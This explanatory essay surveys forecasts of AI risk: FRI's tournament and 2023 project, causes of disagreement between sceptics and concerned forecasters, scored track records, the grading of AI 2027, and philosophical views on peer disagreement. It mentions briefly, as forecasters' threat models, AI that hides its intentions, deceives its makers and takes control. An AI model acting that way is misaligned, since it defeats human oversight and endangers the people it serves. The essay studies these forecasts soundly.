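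Events before 2030 might still bring the camps together. FRI never asked how people would react to several alarming events at once, and these events are probably related. Someone might find four of them much harder to explain away than one.

### The longer run

The most surprising agreement was about the longer run. The sceptics do not think AI is mostly hype, since their median estimate was a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group's median was 88%.

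FRI also asked when, if ever, AI will displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world and hold at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

The typical sceptic therefore expects AI to surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2100, and people to remain in charge for about 350 years after that. Some sceptics attributed part of this interval to AI's need for strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones, and to a long tail of tasks that would still require humans. FRI says the rest needs more research. The concerned group finds this interval the strangest part of the sceptical view, while sceptics find it strange to think that superior intelligence would quickly lead to control.

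The camps also gave similar answers about the next thousand years. They estimated the chance of at least one of three bad outcomes: AI causing human extinction, misaligned AI halving the population, or AI making people so miserable that average well-being falls below 4 out of 10. The median estimate was 40% in the concerned camp and 30% in the sceptical camp.

The two camps disagree partly about when the danger would come, but they also seem to disagree about what it is. If a sceptic spread her 30% evenly over a thousand years, only about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, whereas the concerned participants put most of their 40% there. But the list of outcomes includes some that are far less final than extinction, so the two camps may have reached similar totals by worrying about different outcomes, and their estimates for 2100 suggest that they did.

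| By 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes human extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| People's misuse of AI causes a large drop in well-being | 2% | 4% |

The medians differ by a factor of 600 on the first row, but on the last row the sceptics are the more worried group. The groups seem to disagree mainly about how likely AI is to develop goals of its own that lead to everybody's death, and whether it could achieve them this century. A person can doubt both and still be worried, and one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

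### Analogies and long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the camps started from different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of a widespread and adaptable species very unlikely. The concerned participants tended to start from the precedent of humans, a more intelligent species, spreading around the world as large mammals died out on most continents.

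An argument about whether an AI can hide its intentions, for example, will do little to change either starting point. The sceptic takes it as one more thing that would have to go wrong, while the concerned forecaster takes it as one more way a general pattern might play out. The evidence for this is only what forecasters of AI wrote to explain their answers. Nobody has randomly assigned forecasters to consider one analogy first and then compared their estimates. Forecasters may also choose an analogy because it suits a number they already had in mind.

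The camps also differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments some weight, while the sceptics doubted they were much use for prediction. FRI observed this difference but did not test whether it caused the groups' estimates to differ.

One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the concerned forecasters trust long arguments on every subject or only on AI. If they do so on every subject, they are applying a general method, which may be good or bad, but if they do so only on AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The institute would like to find out by running a similar project on another topic.

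Another commenter suggested that the difference comes from the positions people are defending. Nobody has ever built a technology that killed everyone, so a sceptic can simply point to the historical record. Anyone who thinks the future will depart from that record has to explain how, which naturally takes several steps. On this account, a sceptic would use long arguments too if they had to argue that AI will end ageing by 2050 against an opponent who pointed out that everyone has always aged.

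### Other psychological and social causes

Differences in analogy and method don't explain why one person ends up with the first set and another with the second. Researchers and participants have proposed several deeper causes, but some have much less evidence behind them than others.

**Misjudging exponential growth.** When people extend a steeply rising curve by eye, they usually guess too low. Psychologists established this with problems about numbers and money, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not test it on AI forecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that tournament participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially, which would fit this bias. But the bias can't explain much of the gap in the 2023 project, because both camps gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100. Someone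 who badly underestimated AI's growth would have given a much lower figure.

**Motivated reasoning.** Psychologists have documented on many subjects that people reason towards conclusions they already favour. Karger and colleagues looked for signs of this in the tournament and found that the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and overestimated how much long-run risk other people would report. The researchers read this as consistent with people searching for confirming evidence, which is easier when no outcome is near.

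This is the most direct evidence for any of these causes, but it has other explanations. Someone who believes that AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than today's systems would also have ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones. People of all opinions also tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change people's motives and see whether their estimates moved. They could, for example, promise some people a public review of their reasoning.

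**Peers' opinions.** FRI asked how forecasters would respond if people they respect changed their minds. The median sceptic's forecast would move to 1% if superforecasters as a group changed their view of AI risk by 2030, and to 0.02% if the group did not. This question was among the most informative for the sceptics. The question in the table about five alignment researchers was among the most informative for the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it said the result would make no difference to them.

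These answers from AI forecasters are predictions about how people would react, and real reactions may differ. Rosenberg and colleagues think forecasters are probably being sensible rather than conformist. If a colleague whose judgement you trust changes her mind, she has most likely seen something new. But a group whose members all wait for each other to change their minds can keep the same view for a long time. And if each camp trusts only its own authorities, new evidence has to convince both sets of authorities.

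**Group identity.** About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One sceptic in the 2023 project complained that the other camp spends too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity", and moderators stepped in a few times when a discussion became combative. A participant in the tournament wondered whether putting people into teams with strong identities had made them more stubborn. It might have, but although group loyalty has been studied extensively in other settings, its effect on AI forecasters is still conjecture. FRI could test it by hiding who is a superforecaster and who is an expert.

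**Emotional reaction.** For *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (2025), Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues surveyed 159 Americans about the point when AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. People who were more afraid of this were more likely to expect bad consequences, such as greater loneliness (a correlation of 0.51). People with warmer feelings about it were more likely to expect good ones, such as more jobs (0.62).

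The researchers' model treats feelings as the cause of expectations. That may be right, but a single survey would produce much the same results if people first concluded that AI will be harmful and then became afraid. The participants were also members of the public, who rated their agreement with statements rather than giving probabilities. We don't know whether fear raises professional forecasters' estimates or a dislike of feeling afraid lowers them.

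**Personality.** FRI noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question, met more of their deadlines and answered more emails, and suggested they might be more conscientious. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group is more open to new experiences. A commenter on the tournament added that people prone to anxiety may see the whole world as dangerous, which would explain why the same people gave high estimates for AI, nuclear war and disease. These explanations are conjecture, because nobody gave the participants a personality test. The sceptics may also have been more punctual because most of them were veterans of forecasting tournaments, where meeting deadlines is routine.

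**Selection into professions.** People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are more likely to become AI safety researchers, and people who like base rates are more likely to become superforecasters, so the disagreement may predate their expertise. The difference between the two groups in attendance at effective altruism meetups fits this idea but doesn't show whether people formed their beliefs before or after joining the community.

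Selection can also happen when people decide whether to take part. A commenter on the tournament argued that spending months debating the end of the world with strangers is normal for a superforecaster but strange for a busy academic, so the academics who agreed were probably unusual. He proposed recruiting a third group, such as university researchers in unrelated fields, and paying them to do the same work. If their forecasts ended up near the superforecasters', it would suggest that the experts' higher numbers partly reflect who becomes an expert or who volunteers. FRI has not published such a comparison from either project.

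### The case against each camp

Both camps suspect that the other is biased, and both have a reasonable case.

A critic commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that members of the concerned camp have more to lose by changing their minds than superforecasters do. If the concerned are right, they are among the most important people in history, and their work has the kind of meaning that others find in religious stories of salvation and damnation. A superforecaster who moved from 0.1% to 2% would give up almost nothing. The critic added that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade a group of intelligent people with excellent forecasting records, its supporters should conclude that it isn't good enough.

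The tournament gives this critic some further support, because forecasters who were better at predicting other participants' answers also estimated lower risks of catastrophe and extinction. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since people whose own views are near the middle of a group can more easily guess what the group thinks.

The concerned camp can reply that having a stake in a conclusion doesn't make it false, and that cancer researchers also benefit when people think cancer is important. Its members were also the ones who changed their forecasts in 2023, moving towards the sceptics. Superforecasters have a stake too, because they earned their reputations with a method that starts from the historical record. If they admitted that the record is a poor guide to AI, they would have to accept that their skill may not carry over. The critic accepted that superforecasters might also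 be biased, but thought the pressures on the two sides were very unequal.

The best case against the sceptics is that they had not followed AI closely. McCluskey reported that many superforecasters in 2022 suspected that recent progress was the same sort of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He found this understandable, because anyone who learned about AI from headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with success always about 30 years away. But he thought the field had since begun to understate its progress, and he couldn't get the others to look closely enough to see this. He did make some progress with one person, who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand cause and effect, by pointing him to existing research on the problem.

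A commenter on the tournament noted that several forecasters with especially strong records, including the group Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He warned that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the pattern because he shares their view.

The 2023 project's results count against much of this case. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, questioned specialists, could examine GPT-4, and expected extremely capable AI by 2100, yet they still ended at 0.12%. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also went back to a few of the tournament's forecasters in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and most of them saw no reason to change their answers. The superforecasters were not worse forecasters in general, either. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that they and the experts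 did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

A convincing diagnosis of bias is a reason to give a forecaster's confidence less weight as evidence, but his arguments still have to be judged on their merits. A person can believe something because it flatters him or because his friends believe it and still be correct, so the diagnosis does not establish the right probability.

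Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to apply this to his own estimate of a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction, which was far above the medians of both groups in the tournament. He could not dismiss the participants as foolish or badly motivated, but he thought the objections McCluskey had heard from them were weak. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, and joked that he need not defer to the superforecasters and experts any further because they had refused to defer to each other.

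## What track records show about long-range credences

Superforecasters and AI safety researchers have failed to persuade each other, and we can't tell who is right from a theory about which side is biased. A record of scored forecasts would be a better guide, but hardly anyone has one for questions that took decades to resolve. One small study followed forecasts for 25 years, and most of the other evidence comes from questions that resolved within about three years.

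### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Tetlock and colleagues published the 25-year study in 2024, using forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Each group judged how likely 21 candidates were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 similar questions about border changes and secessions. The researchers counted forecasters as experts on a topic if it was a large part of their professional work. The 1988 group had four proliferation experts, and the 1997 group had 11 proliferation experts and nine border experts.

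The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in multiples of 10%, with instructions to write 0% for anything below 5%. As a result, 65% of all answers were 0%, and the study can't show whether anyone could tell a 3% risk from a 0.3% one.

| Average Brier score | Experts | Other forecasters | Stating the base rate every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
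| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

The last column shows the score for giving every question on a topic the same probability, equal to the share of events that eventually happened. That score is hard to beat because nobody could have known the share in advance, but both groups beat it on both topics. The proliferation experts did best by a wide margin. Their advantage was nearly all in resolution, since both groups were well calibrated overall but the experts were better at distinguishing Pakistan from countries like Sweden. Expertise did not improve scores on the border questions.

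The proliferation experts overestimated the risk less than the non-experts did, even though one might expect specialists to exaggerate the dangers they study. When an expert gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, the forecast was wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts.

These percentages count the same few events many times. Every correct warning about proliferation concerns India, Pakistan or North Korea, and if ten experts predicted Pakistan's bomb, that counts as ten correct forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues checked for one kind of luck by rescoring the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb after 2008, and the experts' lead grew slightly. That makes it less likely that a single near miss explains their lead, but the correct warnings still concern only three countries.

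Errors grew with time on both topics, 2.5 times faster on borders than on proliferation. Some of this growth would occur without any decline in foresight, because more happens in 25 years than in five. Only one of the 42 proliferation questions had come true after five years, and five had after 25. Someone who knew only those two rates would have seen her Brier score worsen from 0.02 to 0.10.

The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly. They wanted variables that would change in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years, for reasons that were fairly well understood. A government usually needs years of work on reactors or centrifuges before it can test a bomb, and a specialist knows what signs to look for. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they favoured the forecasters by asking easy questions about a calm period of history.

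Someone forecasting transformative AI has none of these advantages. She has no list of 21 comparable technologies of which a few will succeed, and some of the quantities she cares about double in months. The study lends more support to forecasts about slowly changing variables that AI might affect. Nadia's question about the share of people living in democracies in 2060 is much like the study's questions, so a specialist might well do better on it than a generalist. But her question is void unless AI has been transformative by 2050, and in that case the share may no longer change slowly.

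One question in the study was closer to the dispute over AI catastrophe. In 1997 the proliferation experts thought it less likely than the other forecasters did that anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 or 25 years. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse than the non-experts (0.85 against 0.73). Anyone who gives a disaster a low probability will score well as long as it doesn't happen, whether or not the probability was reasonable.

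The experts' skill didn't help with the longest forecasts either. The two groups gave almost the same chance of nuclear war over 50 and 100 years, so there was no disagreement that a better track record could help settle.

### Old forecasts that nobody can score

There is little evidence besides this study. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, by Luke Muehlhauser, reviews forecasts of events at least ten years away. Muehlhauser found that people cite old predictions that came true or ones that failed, depending on whether they believe in long-range forecasting. He wanted more systematic evidence, but concluded that it is hard to learn much from the historical record.

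Vague wording is one obstacle to checking old forecasts. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check (it reached about 370). It is harder to check a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that beats people at chess would count. The forecast came true in 1997 if it does, but failed if the machine must also hold a conversation.

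Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources available for checking it give substantially different figures.

Most old forecasts also lack probabilities. Herbert Simon didn't give one for his failed prediction about machines doing all human work by 1985, so we don't know how confident he was and can learn little about his calibration from the failure.

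Even precise forecasts with probabilities may be accurate only because the questions were easy. To find out, a researcher needs to compare them with a poll of educated people at the time or with a simple rule such as extending the trend, but old studies rarely include either. Researchers seldom planned to check the answers, so forecasters had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser commissioned a study of at least 400 old forecasts to get round these problems, but some of them also made its results difficult to learn from.

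His list is a good test of current forecasts. LEAP's questions mostly pass because they have specific wording, dates, probabilities and prizes for accuracy. A chief executive's remark that AI will cure most diseases "within a decade or so" fails nearly every part of the test.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. They covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. The biggest surprises were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute. The first three rows are benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems.

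| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI's abilities, the superforecasters more so. The experts gave each result in the four rows between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. How strongly this supports the experts' view of AI depends on how independent the results are. If they were fully independent, we could multiply the four ratios, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If they amount to a single result, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. The right figure is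 somewhere in between, and probably nearer the lower one, because better language models raised all four scores at once.

The superforecasters were closer than the experts on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

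The experts expected more from new technology in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

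However, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that kept moving as before. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

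These results should make us cautious about using our judgment to depart from a trend when forecasting two or three years ahead, but they don't show that a trend is a good guide to 2100. Every trend eventually changes, and an error in the assumed growth rate that hardly matters after three years can make a forecast useless after 75.

The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range estimates deserve more trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. These results don't support the claim that the best forecasters are worried about AI or the claim that they aren't.

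This result is weaker than it may sound. Many of the 38 questions are correlated, so they probably measure skill poorly, and a real link could easily go undetected. The accuracy scores also cover every topic, and skill at forecasting hydrogen prices has no obvious connection to skill at forecasting AI risk. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate forecasters believe about 2100, and those beliefs could still be wrong.

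Before the tournament started, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-range questions that stand in for the long-range ones.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The tournament's superforecasters were mostly sceptical about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the scores for a survey of people with the opposite outlook. The survey drew 421 forecasters, mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought such machines had more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as extinction.

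| At the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
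| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts of benchmark scores were good, though two were easier to make than they look. OpenAI's new o3 model raised the starting value to 24% on FrontierMath and almost 72% on SWE-bench Verified, and some forecasters may have seen these results before answering.

The worst misses were about the world outside the tests, where some forecasts were too low and others too high. These unusually bullish forecasters expected little more than half the revenue that the companies achieved, partly because the starting figure was several months old. But tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of AI's biological, chemical and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. They expected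 public concern to grow several times more than it did.

LEAP's questions about the end of 2026 are close to resolving. One is about the longest time horizon, at 80% reliability, that any AI system will have reached in METR's tests by then. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

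In 18 days the record passed the public's forecast for the whole year and came most of the way to the experts'. The experts' forecast hasn't failed yet, because an expert whose median is 3.4 hours thinks a higher figure is as likely as a lower one. But the question is about the year's longest horizon, so the answer can't be lower than the record of 3 hours and 6 minutes, and the experts' median will be either about right or too low.

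The experts' longer forecast looks more doubtful. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours around September 2027. The median expert gave 2030 as the year by which eight hours would be 50% likely, and the median superforecaster gave 2028. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or many of them may never have compared their two answers.

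The Forecasting Research Institute saw a similar pattern in an earlier round about AI research. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Mathematics may supply another early answer. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In late November 2026 the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. He added that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. If mathematicians accept the proof, the answer to LEAP's question is almost certainly yes.

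### Grading *AI 2027*

Most of the forecasters so far underestimated AI's abilities, but Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) overestimated them in *AI 2027*, at least at first. They published a month-by-month scenario in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superhuman during 2027. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for this, but their median dates were somewhat later, so a delay of a year or two would be less of a failure than the title suggests.

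The AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario several times by estimating how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a milestone ten months away in the scenario would take about 15 months to reach.

The average combines overestimates and underestimates. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The forecasters also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now think the lead was two months at most.

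The 65% depends on some debatable choices. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the forecasters first averaged within each category and then across categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The grade for time horizons depends on which curve is used, because the group drew its published curve incorrectly. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the published curve predicted, but 104% as fast as the curve the group's model produced.

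In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. They had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which may explain part of the rise. They named public attention to AI as their biggest error. The survey they use to measure it had shown no increase, although they believe AI has become much more prominent. They also seem to have been wrong about China, which in the scenario had merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

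Then, in November, AI's contribution to AI research moved ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario, and they moved their forecasts earlier as a result. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the estimate covers only one company. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain mistakes, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

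Staff at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the group's models before publication and arrived at later dates. The company reports that three of the scenario's forecasters moved towards its more cautious view during 2025, and that two of them moved back in early 2026. FutureSearch had found the scenario far-fetched, but a year later it thought many of its specific predictions were alarmingly close to reality.

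The group deserves credit for making checkable predictions and publishing its misses, but it chose the measures, the weights and the corrections. An outsider using the same evidence could have reached a grade noticeably higher or lower than 65%. The record is also too short to test the most important part of the scenario, in which AI systems deceive their makers and take control, because the steps up to late 2026 mostly involve better tools and bigger companies.

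### From benchmarks to the fate of the world

The superforecasters gave AI's actual progress a probability of about 10%. Many people conclude from this that the superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction caused by AI must also be far too low.

A person's forecasts of test scores and of social change usually come from the same picture of AI, so evidence against that picture weakens both forecasts. Somebody who thought in 2022 that language models were mostly hype would have given low figures for both. The misses also extend beyond test scores. The 2025 forecasters underestimated revenue, which measures what customers will pay for, and how soon OpenAI would raise its rating of biological risk.

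Mei gave her three models weights of 0.4 for "trends continue", 0.4 for "progress slows" and 0.2 for "something essential is missing". Suppose she chose these weights before seeing any of the results above, and now judges that such results were three times as likely if trends continue as under either of the other models. Her weights would become 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11.

| Mei's credence in transformative AI | Before | After |
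|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 34% | 50% |
| By 2100 | 76% | 85% |

The surprise greatly raises her credence that transformative AI will arrive by 2035. It raises her credence for 2100 much less, because she already thought transformative AI would probably arrive this century. The surprise is not direct evidence about whether the arrival will go well. If she gives AI a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe regardless of when it arrives, her estimate of the total risk by 2100 rises only from 3.8% to 4.3%.

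She may think an early arrival is more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare. Suppose she puts the risk at 10% if transformative AI arrives by 2035 and 3% if it arrives later this century. Her total then rises from 4.7% to 6.1%, which is a noticeable change but far too small to turn a sceptic into a concerned forecaster.

The tournament's superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction risk when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, but their estimate stayed below the AI experts'. Both camps in the 2023 project already thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100, so faster benchmark progress can't settle their disagreement.

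Another reason for caution is that several steps separate a high test score from a change in society. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree much less about how fast test scores will rise than about what high scores mean. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as well as people who expected them later, so two people can make equally good forecasts for next year and still disagree sharply about 2040.

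This is partly because benchmark tasks need clear instructions and a way of checking the answer. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a small example. In January 2026 its author made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, giving five about an 80% chance and five harder ones about a 20% chance. She checked them in August.

AI had already beaten a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would, and had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably produced a passable visual novel. It had not organised a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

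She didn't automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes, such as AI replacing a company's researchers. She had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Her count of successes was also unremarkable. Her forecasts implied that AI would succeed at about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones by December. In August she counted three successes among the easier tasks and only a debatable one, in mathematics, among the harder ones.

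The same caution applies to forecasters who expected too much. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but that is weak evidence that its forecasters overestimate the danger of superhuman AI. Similarly, the tournament's experts were far too optimistic about green hydrogen, but that error does not imply that climate change is harmless.

A forecaster who badly underestimated benchmark progress should move her forecast dates for AI capabilities earlier. How much she should raise her estimate of catastrophe depends on why it was low. If she wrote 0.4% because she thought AI would never be very capable, the recent record undermines her main reason. But if she expects people to notice a dangerous system and switch it off, high scores on mathematics benchmarks barely weaken her argument. Evidence about how people and institutions respond would be more relevant, but that record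 is short and mixed.

### What the 2030 questions could settle

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Some concern economic outcomes that benchmarks don't measure, such as the share of adults in rich countries who are in the labour force and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. If AI can do most office tasks by then and these figures have barely changed, people who doubt that benchmark gains lead quickly to social change will have a much stronger case. Large changes would support the opposite view, unless a recession or pandemic explains them.

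Another question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, since both groups thought he probably wouldn't. The result will also depend on Bostrom's own idea of AGI.

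The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to check whether people who were accurate after three years are still accurate after eight. If they aren't, a good short-range record will be a poor reason to trust anyone's forecast for 2100. If they are, that will be encouraging, but the questions people most want to ask will still be about outcomes 70 years beyond those already checked.

What happens by 2030 will help least in judging forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by then and another gives 0.08%, the figures LEAP's median expert gave for rapid and slow progress. If no catastrophe happens, the result favours the second forecaster by 1.01 to 1, so someone undecided between the two would raise their credence in the second from 50% to about 50.2%.

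## Combining opposed forecasts and updating them

The questions that resolve in 2030 will provide little evidence about whose forecast of catastrophe is right. Anyone who wants to form a credence now has to decide how much weight to give people who disagree, and how to revise that credence as news comes in.

### How far to move towards someone who disagrees

Philosophers have argued for some twenty years about how to respond to disagreement, mostly using cases much simpler than AI. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who each work out an equal share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should be about as confident in the other's answer as in her own. Philosophers call this the conciliatory view.

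Adam Elga defends a similar view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Suppose one of the friends sticks to her own answer every time they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she will believe that she was right and he was wrong each time. She could then conclude that she is better at arithmetic, although neither of them has checked any of the answers.

Thomas Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) defends a more steadfast view. Suppose Ruth and Sam have the same evidence about a claim, and it supports a credence of 20%. Ruth weighs it correctly and says 20%, while Sam misreads it and says 80%. If both move to 50%, Ruth gives up a correct answer because Sam made a mistake. Kelly thinks the original evidence still counts, so Sam should move further than Ruth.

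However, Sam also believes he read the evidence correctly. Kelly is probably right about what ideal reasoners would do, but "stand firm if you reasoned well" is poor advice for people forecasting AI's effects in 2100, because none of them can check their reasoning against a known answer.

The conciliatory view applies in full only to peers, people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the matter. Elga accepts that the two sides in a dispute like the one over abortion disagree about so many related questions that neither need regard the other as a peer. The camps in FRI's 2023 project were in a similar position, because they also disagreed about historical analogies and long theoretical arguments. But if this is enough to dismiss an opponent, then people who disagree more have less obligation to listen to each other.

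Christensen avoids this result by requiring that any reason for dismissing someone's forecast be independent of the reasoning in dispute. A sceptic can discount a concerned forecaster for having a poor forecasting record or not having read the research, but not for believing the argument for AI risk. By this standard, neither camp has good grounds for ignoring the other. The sceptics spent more hours on the project, the concerned group had more specialist knowledge, and the earlier tournament's superforecasters and experts have been about equally accurate so far. Both camps should probably move their forecasts noticeably towards each other, though not necessarily to the midpoint.

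In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a stronger result, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains. Rational people can't have different credences if they start with identical priors and have common knowledge of each other's current credences and rationality. A prior is a credence held before seeing the evidence. But real people seldom start with identical priors, and it can be hard to establish what somebody honestly believes.

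Opponents who work together sometimes change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said when asked whether an adversarial collaboration had shifted their own or their opponent's beliefs. About 34% described a shift, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

How far to move also depends on what the other person knows. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 10%, and each sees evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Both end at 25%. If they saw the same evidence, they should stay there. But if they saw independent pieces of evidence, the two pieces together are nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, so both should move to 50%. Averaging their credences would give 25% in either case, which is too low when the evidence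 is independent.

A group of forecasters provides less information when its members share sources. If the errors of a hundred forecasters all have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their forecasts is only about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasts. A hundred AI safety researchers who learned the subject from the same few essays, or a hundred superforecasters who read each other's comments, might therefore deserve much less weight than a hundred people who worked separately.

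### Combining 20% and 0.12%

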